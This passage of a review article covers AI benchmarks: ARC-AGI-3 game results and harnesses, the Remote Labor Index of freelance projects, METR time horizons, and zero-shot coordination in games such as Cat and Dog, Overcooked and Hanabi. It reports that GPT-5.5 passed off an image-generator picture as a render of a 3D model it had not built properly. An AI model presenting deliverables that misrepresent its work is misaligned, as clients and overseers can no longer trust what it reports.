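Astra's action counts fit this account. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. That baseline is the median person who finished the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. The Foundation found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. It had expected humans to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

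Some researchers have their agents write the world model as a program. In *Schema* (2026), the agent writes code that predicts each next frame, checks the code against the game so far, and uses it to plan. Across four configurations of leading models, this raised scores on the public games from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2%. Planning also mattered. In one test without the planner, the agent's program correctly predicted all 252 earlier transitions, but the agent worked out its route itself and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system.

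*Algebraic World Model* describes a similar system that raised Claude Opus 5 from 40.7% to 99.9% on the public games. Over the 25 games, the system recorded 742 concepts as pieces of code and withdrew 143 of them when it revised its models. In ka59, Opus 4.7 had lacked this ability to drop a false rule. Neither result is much evidence of performance on unfamiliar games, because the researchers could study the public ones while designing their systems. Such gains may not carry over to other games. In an experiment in the technical report, a harness that Duke University researchers had developed on three of the public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on yet another.

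### Systems that ran offline, and models that lag

The Foundation's annual competition requires entries to run without internet access, which excludes models such as GPT-6 and Claude. Winners must also publish their code. The results came out on 4 December 2026. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, Faisal reports, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. In the ARC-AGI-2 track, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25%.

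Tufa Labs had also won a mid-year prize, with a system called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, the system used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, which wrote and ran Python code to examine the board and choose its actions. The harness continually dropped the oldest messages, keeping only the standing instructions and recent history. Tufa Labs found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised. The third-placed entry could generate several candidate actions and choose among them, but its best run had these features switched off.

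*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a more elaborate agent that tests a guess about the rules with a few actions at a time and writes the results to files. The files hold confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and they remain available when the model's context fills up. To fit a model with 176 billion parameters onto one graphics card, Frieder removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. The agent had nine hours for the games and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. That score isn't directly comparable with Tufa Labs' winning result, because the prizes depend on a separate private evaluation.

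Frieder credits the result to many complementary design and training choices, not to any single component. Part of the training used reinforcement learning, and none of it used the test games.

Most smaller and open models score far below these figures in the Foundation's own tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%, and Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 2.82%. The competition entries suggest that an open model can learn the games reasonably well with a harness built for that purpose. But the models also differ, so the harness can't account for the whole gap, and the Foundation would say that such a score partly measures the intelligence of the people who designed the harness.

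### General ability or a mastered format

One could take the scores from September onward to mean that a general ability to learn has arrived. GPT-6 Astra and its rivals did well on hidden games with mechanics unlike the public ones, using memory settings that their developers offer for any task. Some evidence from other games points the same way. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. OpenAI points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. (It is a sequel, so the model probably knew a good deal about its predecessor.)

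According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team sees the same combination of goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which a mathematician produced with Claude in November 2026. Like the games, a proof has a definite target, and a computer can check whether the prover has reached it.

On a sceptical reading, developers have mastered only a limited format. The grid, the controls and the general style of the games have been public since March, and the Foundation released preview games as early as July 2025. A lab could generate thousands of imitation games and train a model on them, as the Foundation suspects happened with the older puzzles. Its technical report calls this domain-specific overfitting and says the official leaderboard will discount it as far as possible. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model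 from memorising them but not from practising on similar games, and nobody can tell from the scores whether this happened.

The history of the series supports the sceptics. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in July. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Being good at finding rules in a set of examples evidently did not make these models good at discovering rules by acting, and skill at ARC-AGI-3 might turn out to be just as narrow.

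In July, when GPT-5.6's score was new, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the question of whether such low results were an artefact that would disappear once models had better memory or a better grasp of unknown games. Both then improved, and the low scores disappeared, at least among the leading models. The article's other question, what would happen with ARC-AGI-4, is still open.

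The ARC Prize Foundation regards Astra as meaningful progress toward generalisation and a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It says the benchmark has a tightly bounded scope and format, uses games with deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals, and does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where the best model still misses almost a fifth of the available score.

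This position fits the evidence better than either extreme. The leading models can now learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from very little experience, which no system could do reliably at the start of 2026. Some of this skill may come from practice with similar games. The next case, on paid freelance projects, is about whether the skill helps with ordinary work, where goals are vaguer.

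### What would count as a solution

A convincing test would drop the features that make the ARC-AGI-3 games tractable. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so one careful observation can establish a rule. If a lever worked only 80% of the time, an agent that saw it fail once could not tell a wrong theory from bad luck. It would have to repeat the experiment and decide when it had seen enough. The environment should also change while the agent is thinking, which would penalize long deliberation in a way the present formula does not.

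The goal would also need to be less definite. An ARC-AGI-3 player does not know at first how to win, but it learns that its guess was right when the game moves on to the next level. A simulated workshop could instead have machines that sometimes jam, orders that change during the day, and customers who complain without saying exactly what is wrong. The agent would get no signal that it had won, and would have to judge for itself which improvements were worth making.

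Above all, the format should be new to the developers. An outside group would have to design several kinds of environment and keep even the controls and appearance secret until the test. Human testers would face the same conditions as the agents, including the same freedom to take notes. Because luck would now play a part, both people and agents would need many runs. The problem would be solved if an agent with its ordinary memory settings and no harness built for the test matched the median person on first contact in every format.

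The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Strong scores in the first week would greatly strengthen the case that the leading models have a general ability to learn. If the models instead start near zero again and catch up only after developers have had half a year with the format, that would support the sceptics' view of ARC-AGI-3.

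## The Remote Labor Index: completing real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, most of which a client had already paid a professional to do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI released it in October 2025. Like ARC-AGI-3, it tests generalisation, because each project is new to the agent and the projects have little in common. Unlike a player of ARC-AGI-3's games, an agent that has made an advertisement, for example, gets no sign of whether it has succeeded.

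To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They recruited 358 freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They then discarded unsuitable projects and added some from elsewhere, ending up with 23 categories, including animation, 3D modelling, architecture, audio production, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633.

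For each project, the agent receives a brief, a folder of input files, and a list of file formats that the judges can open. The brief describes the work and lists the files to deliver. The standing instructions tell the agent to produce those files and not to "ask any questions". The researchers keep 230 of the projects private.

Trained evaluators then compare the agent's files with the professional's. They judge whether the agent's version satisfies the brief at least as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. If the professional's version has a small flaw, they forgive a similar flaw in the agent's. Three evaluators decide each project by majority vote, and the share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. The researchers first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but a design could meet every item on it and still fall short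 of professional standards.

### A ring from brief to verdict

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what agents produced for several projects in July 2026. In one project, a client has an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wants to see it with a marquise cut, a pointed oval. The agent gets a photograph of the ring and a table of its specifications, and has to deliver a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold.

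Claude Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models had, but on closer inspection its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded and looked unprofessional. The Center concluded that a client would not accept the ring as finished work. The Center's summary of the brief does not mention prongs, but a jeweller would know to shape them properly without being told.

GPT-5.5 failed another project in a more misleading way. The client wanted a dimensioned floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator and did not show the 3D model it was supposed to depict. The 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

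### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. Together these were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Mazeika and colleagues categorized the evaluators' reasons for rejecting work and found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. A deliverable could have several faults. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and a house looked different from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

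The table shows how scores have risen since then, by month of publication. The July figures are the Center's, and the November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Month | Model or agent | Automation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9 |
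| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

GPT-6 Astra, which had all but completed ARC-AGI-3 in September, managed only about a fifth of these projects.

Some of the improvement up to July came from better test conditions. The 2025 agents spent an average of $2.34 per deliverable. In July, the Center gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a second agent to criticise its work, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is better evidence that the models themselves improved, since Anthropic presumably tested both under similar conditions.

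The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, adjusting the judge until it accepted older models' work at the same rate as people did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people had accepted 6.25%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it could not reliably operate the software needed to inspect the files, such as the 3D model that shows the bathroom picture is fake.

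### How errors compound

Long projects give an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose a project takes 100 steps, a mistake in any one of them ruins the result, and each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the probability per step rises to 0.999, the chance is 90% for 100 steps, but 37% for 1,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it errs with probability e at each step and later catches and fixes a fraction c of its errors, its chance of finishing n steps without a lasting error is

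(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes 90% of its errors completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, the same rate as an agent that errs on 0.1% of steps and fixes none of its errors. To match that rate over 1,000 steps, the first agent would have to fix 99% of its errors.

The Center's critic is an attempt to raise c. It opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief. The other agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. The Center added the critic because agents tended to overrate their own work, and found that it improved results.

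However, a critic can only send back work it recognises as wrong. A crash is easy to detect, but an agent that cannot tell a well-made prong from a clumsy one will approve the clumsy one however often it looks. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out. Checks can also repeat an earlier mistake. If an agent misreads a measurement in the first step and uses its own notes for every later check, all the checks will pass despite the error.

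### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵇ)

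where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time. If H is 2 hours and b is 1, the agent should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty. It does not show how long an agent can work by itself, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

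METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, as the formula for error correction would lead one to expect.

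By early 2026, METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The shortage of long tasks left the Opus 4.6 estimate with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

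In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some kinds of work but were weaker on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

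The trend is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from November, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical workers by as much as those workers differ from one another.

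The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can make it harder for an AI by different amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

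### Random slips or missing skills

METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. If failures were only random slips, an agent with a 50% chance of success at a task would get the same result on all six of six attempts only 1 time in 32. On these tasks at least, the outcome depended much more on whether GPT-5 had the necessary skill than on luck.

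The Remote Labor Index supports the same conclusion. The Center grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals and found that agents did no worse on longer ones, and if anything slightly better. Agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Human hours are only a rough guide to the number of steps an agent takes, so this does not refute the argument that errors compound over many steps. But accumulating errors, which the spring 2026 list of open challenges blamed for failures on long tasks, explain little about which freelance projects agents fail.

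### What the briefs leave out

Every project in the index comes with all the information needed to complete it. Employees and freelancers usually have to collect some of it themselves, by asking colleagues, sitting in meetings or remembering what the client disliked before. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on the index to rise as AI becomes more useful, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they left out work that requires a team or contact with the client. They also left out search-engine optimisation and other work whose quality becomes clear only with time.

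METR's tasks have the same limitation. The people it times know as little about a project as a new employee would, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can replace a day's work by a longtime employee. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried to include some of the missing context by testing models on their own jobs. The tasks included graphic design and planning research, and the models had to gather background information as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average, though work can earn most of the points and still be unusable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2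 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in a later round, including the two in its title, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch is one small organisation, but its result suggests that Fable 5.2's 41.3% would not carry over to a job with less complete instructions.

In other ways the index understates what agents can do. A client could reply that the ring's prongs looked clumsy, and the agent might fix them in a few minutes. The index allows only one delivery, so the ring counts as a failure. The index also excludes content writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects.

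The human standard also varies in quality. It is one professional's work on each project, which was sometimes excellent and sometimes just good enough to be paid for. That work scores 100% by definition. Mazeika and colleagues did not report how often a second freelancer with the same brief would have matched the first, so nobody knows whether another freelancer would score, say, 95% or 60%. An agent at 41.3% could therefore be further from an ordinary freelancer than it looks, or much closer.

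The evaluators are not the clients, and in 2025 they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly everything failed, and two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about as often. More reassuringly, two of the researchers rechecked 50 random comparisons and found no good work among the rejects. Judging should get harder as agents' mistakes become less obvious, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall.

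### What would count as a solution for open-ended work

A score of 100% on the index would show that agents can make almost anything a complete brief describes. To test open-ended work, researchers could ask businesses for jobs that take several weeks and begin with no more than a short message, such as "our online shop looks dated". An agent and several professionals would each do every job. They would have the same access to the client's files and staff, and could ask questions and show drafts. The client would be free to change their mind halfway through, and would not know which of the contractors was an AI. (They would have to communicate in writing.)

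The client would then choose which versions to accept. Researchers would record how many hours the client spent explaining, checking and correcting, because an agent that needs constant supervision has not taken over the work. Six months later, they would check whether the new shop sold more.

Open-ended work would be solved if, in every kind of work tested, clients accepted the agent's results as often as the median professional's, and the agent took no more of the clients' time and caused serious damage no more often. Using several professionals for each job would also show how much competent people differ, which the present index cannot show. The test would have to use jobs that businesses posted after the model's release, and it should include the kinds of work that the index left out because they need a team or take months to judge.

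## Overcooked, Yokai and Hanabi: cooperating with an unfamiliar partner

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that works well with teammates it has never met, without prior arrangement. Peter Stone and three colleagues posed it in 2010. People cooperate this way in casual soccer games, where strangers agree within minutes on who will keep goal.

Early systems gave the agent a list of the kinds of teammate it might meet. PLASTIC, a well-known example described in *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025), keeps a probability for each kind, updates the probabilities as the teammate acts, and follows the policy that suits the most likely kind. *RECOLLAB* instead uses a language model to identify the kind from a short description of the teammate's behaviour and some similar past examples. In one kitchen of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the model picked the right kind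 out of five 96% of the time, compared with 58% for PLASTIC. But the system still treats a teammate who fits none of the five kinds as one of them.

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an independently developed partner from the first encounter, without joint training. The developers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on how to play the particular game. Two papers from November 2026 share two authors but reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether language-model agents can do this.

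### Scoring partners who have never met

Researchers usually describe these games as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. A Dec-POMDP extends the POMDP to n agents that act at the same time, each see only part of the state, and all receive the same reward. Each agent i has an action set Aⁱ and an observation set Oⁱ, and follows a policy πⁱ(aⁱ | τⁱ), where τⁱ is the history of its own observations and actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) and the reward function R(s, a) depend on the joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ). The game lasts H steps, and a discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less.

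Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete even for a designer who controls every agent. Designers who work separately face a further problem, because agents that follow different joint policies may not work well together even if each policy is excellent.

For two players, the expected total reward when one follows π¹ and the other follows π² is

J(π¹, π²) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over the steps t = 0, …, H − 1.

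This is the self-play score of the joint policy π = (π¹, π²), because the two halves developed together. If someone else independently develops a joint policy ρ, the cross-play score comes from exchanging halves and averaging over the two ways of assigning the roles:

XP(π, ρ) = ½ [ J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²) ]

If two policies have high self-play scores and a low cross-play score, each can play the game well, but only with a familiar partner.

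### Cat and Dog

A small game called Cat and Dog shows how this happens. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two players, Alice and Bob, share all points. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points but lets Bob see the animal, or end the game, which earns 1 point. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gains half a point.

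Two conventions work perfectly. The light can mean "cat" when it is on and "dog" when it is off, or the reverse. Players who share either convention always score 10. But suppose Alice and Bob have each picked a convention at random. They agree half the time, so their average score is

½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0.

Removing the wall guarantees −5 + 10 = 5. If the chance that the partner uses the same convention is p, signalling with the light earns 20p − 10 on average, which is more than 5 only when p is above 75%. A player with no reason to expect a stranger to share its convention should therefore remove the wall.

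Self-play leads agents away from this choice. Early in training, Alice may by chance turn on the light slightly more often for cats. Bob then earns more by guessing "cat" when he sees the light, which in turn rewards Alice for using it that way. This chance pattern becomes a fixed rule, and another training run can settle on the opposite rule just as easily. Both runs score 10 in self-play, so nothing in training discourages either rule.

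Larger games allow many more such accidents. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that hint "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left. In one test in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four agents had to reach four different places, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with the teammates they had trained with and 77 with agents from other training runs.

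### Training an agent for strangers

Other-Play, a variant of self-play from 2020, randomly relabels the game for one of the partners during training. Each relabelling φ must be a symmetry, meaning that it changes names but leaves the game the same. The agent maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries. In Cat and Dog, randomly swapping "on" and "off" for Bob makes any light convention fail half the time, so it earns 0 on average and the agent learns to remove the wall instead. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 permutations of the five colours, according to *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022). Because the partner may see blue as red, a rule specific to blue hints fails.

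Other-Play requires the designer to supply the game's symmetries, as *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) acknowledges. Finding them is computationally hard, and many games have no neat ones. Later researchers tried to remove this requirement. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn useful relabellings. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) train a sequence of policies, each of which learns to play with the one before it.

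Off-Belief Learning, from 2021, has an agent interpret its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy, for example one that acts at random. If Alice had worked the light at random, it would give Bob no information about the animal, so he ignores it. If she removes the wall, Bob can see the animal whatever her reasons were. Independent runs that start from the same reference policy tend to reach compatible rules. But the method needs a simulator in which to replay imagined histories, and it takes a lot of computation to run. Hayler and colleagues point out that an agent that treats its partner's past as random also discards any convention the two have formed during the game.

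Population training has the agent practise with many different partners. These partners are meant to cover the behaviour of future ones, but often they don't. *PopGen* (2026) reports a test in Overcooked with partners that do only half of the cooking. When the partner would only plate and serve soup, a cook trained by self-play never put an onion in the pot. Cooks from two population methods also stuck to plating. *PopGen*'s new method, which creates more varied training partners, produced a cook that added about five onions per game.

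Kang and colleagues varied the training partners by penalising them for entering certain situations, such as standing in a particular spot, so that they had to find other ways to do the task. In an Overcooked kitchen with a ring-shaped corridor, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 287 with their own partners and 41 in cross-play. A standard population method closed that gap, but its scores were only 159 with its own partners and 166 in cross-play. The new method scored 333 with its own partners and 316 in cross-play.

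However, these kitchens are a limited test of coordination. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) notes that the standard layouts offer only onions and one fixed recipe, so a cook is unsure of little except where its partner will move.

### Language models in nine small games

Language models might be better prepared for unfamiliar partners than these networks, since they were trained on a lot of text about how people behave. Hayler and colleagues tested this with nine small games that each isolate one difficulty. In Narrow Tunnel, two players have to swap ends of a passage with room for only one in the middle. The game recreates a situation from a video in which two Waymo self-driving cars each kept waiting for the other. In Brittle Bridge, the bridge collapses if both players stay on it too long, so one has to hold back while the other crosses.

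The researchers used two kinds of agent. A text agent receives a description of the game and its history and chooses one move at a time. A code agent writes a program for both roles before the game starts. In the instructions for both kinds, the researchers explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high cross-play score.

In Cat and Dog, text agents from different companies scored well below the safe 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither meaning of the light was inherently preferable, then used "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted "on" as naturally meaning the dog. Three models, including Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of the nine games, even when each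 played with a copy of itself.

The code agents came from five models. In Cat and Dog, their programs averaged 9.75 in self-play and −0.51 with programs from other models, close to the 0 that random conventions would give. Many programs used the words to choose a convention. Putting "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off" pairs the cat with the light on, but other programs treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs the cat with the light off. A German description would also reverse the order of the animals, since *Hund* comes before *Katze* alphabetically.

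Rewording the game without changing its rules also affected the text agents. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with red and blue lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often. In German, Qwen3-14B ended the game early more often. The researchers also told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, which could have been a good reason to use the light. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%, but it turned on the light for both animals.

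The names of actions and cards can also help unfamiliar partners coordinate. In a modified card game called Tiny Hanabi, two conventions were equally good and a safe move guaranteed 8 points. The programs mostly matched action A with card 1 and action C with card 2, following alphabetical and numerical order, and averaged 9.5 out of 10 with programs from other models. Older methods that ignore names would have scored 8 with the safe move. In the original version, only the opposite matching, A with 2 and C with 1, earns the full 10. Some programs chose that matching while others followed alphabetical order, and the average fell to 6.5.

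### Shared written principles

Developers of zero-shot agents can agree on a general training method. For language models, Hayler and colleagues propose that every developer instead add the same short text of principles to the prompt. Their handwritten version tells an agent to avoid any signal or division of roles that it could swap for an equally good one. With this text, every pairing of four models scored exactly 5 in Cat and Dog. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games worked much less well.

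The principles lowered the failure rate in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But they could also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round variant of Cat and Dog, players can give up points to reveal the answer once and then agree on a signal for the remaining rounds. Without the principles, copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points but failed in 16% of games. With the principles, they gave up points for the answer every time and always scored 50. In Brittle Bridge, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed more often with the principles because each waited for the other to go first.

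Code agents benefited clearly in only two games. The researchers also had a language model search for better principles. The ones it found were about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten ones and included an instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations. They helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten principles did, but still included no rule for when to risk a new convention.

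### Agents that write, test and revise a policy

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got much better results with newer models. They gave ordinary coding agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, a description of a game and two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. An agent could run its program against itself, study what went wrong and revise it, but it never saw a program from another run. They ran each model six times with differently worded prompts. The finished programs then played without further help from the models.

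One of the games, Overcooked V2, addresses the weakness of the old kitchens by varying the recipe and hiding it from one of the cooks. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In the "grounded" kitchens, the informed cook can press a button that displays the recipe, but the team loses 5 points each time. In the "demo" kitchens, the informed cook can show the recipe by putting the first ingredient in a shared pot. The "test-time" kitchens offer neither option, so the cooks have to establish a signal while they play.

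| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own partner | Ordinary self-play, cross-play | Best earlier method, cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 196 |
| Demo, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | 83 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | 7 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 218 |

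(Cross-play here pairs programs or networks from separate runs of the same method.)

Fable 5.1's programs beat the earlier method 218 to 23 in the wide test-time kitchen. This lead partly reflects cooking skill, since the earlier method scored only 95 even with its own partner. Ordinary self-play is a cleaner comparison because its agents cooked well with a familiar partner, scoring 194, but fell to −30 with an unfamiliar one. Fable 5.1's programs fell only from 231 to 218.

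In one of these programs, the informed cook signals one recipe by standing on the left and facing left, and the other by standing on the right and facing right. Its partner considers 17 possible explanations of this behaviour, including that it means nothing, rather than assuming it knows the code. It updates their probabilities according to how the signals change around each delivery. Only the receiver adapts in this program, but in some of GPT-6 Astra's programs for the simple test-time kitchen, the sender adapts too. It remembers which signals led to the right ingredient and tries another if the receiver does nothing. If the signal changes while food is already in the pot, the receiver can treat this as a correction and put the unwanted dish aside.

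Yokai is a cooperative game in which players secretly look at face-down cards and move them around to group the colours. They cannot talk, so they have to learn from the cards a partner moves and where the partner puts them. With nine cards and perfect memory, the best earlier method scored 4.8 in cross-play, and GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3. With imperfect memory, earlier methods scored almost nothing, while Fable 5.1 reached 6.9 and Astra 6.5. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, though over only 25 games.

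Only the strongest models did this well throughout. In the wide test-time kitchen, Claude Opus 5 scored 120 and GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, scored 4.

### Hanabi and the hybrid method

The coding agents did worse in Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25. Without extra help, Fable 5.1's programs scored 19.5 in cross-play and Astra's 19.4. The best earlier method, self-play with a bonus for keeping choices varied, scored 24.4. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write explicit rules for what a long history of hints implies, whereas a neural network can learn this over billions of moves.

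Serious Hanabi players often use written conventions. In one popular set, the H-group conventions, a player can give a hint about fives to tell a partner to keep a card they were about to discard. The coding agents received the beginner's guide to these conventions, and their programs then played with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows the same rules. Fable 5.1's score with the bot rose from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot gets with a copy of itself. Shared conventions make this easier than cooperating with a complete stranger, but people who meet for the first time often share conventions too.

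The hybrid method uses the program as a teacher for a neural network. The network learns from self-play and also pays a penalty when it disagrees with the program:

L = L_SP + λ L_CE, with L_CE = −E[ log π(a_code | τ) ]

Here L_SP is the self-play part of the training objective, and a_code is the move the program would make after the history τ. L_CE is large when the network gives that move a low probability, and λ, set to 0.2, is the weight on L_CE. The L_CE term pushes the network toward the written conventions, and self-play improves its skill.

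The hybrid taught by Astra's program scored 24.1 in cross-play and 22.0 with Will-Hanabi. The second score is higher than Will-Hanabi gets when paired with a copy of itself. With bots trained on more than 147,000 games between people, the hybrid scored 21.8, compared with 19.7 for Off-Belief Learning. Its advantage over Astra's program did not hold in five-player games, where the program did slightly better with Will-Hanabi.

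### How both papers can be right

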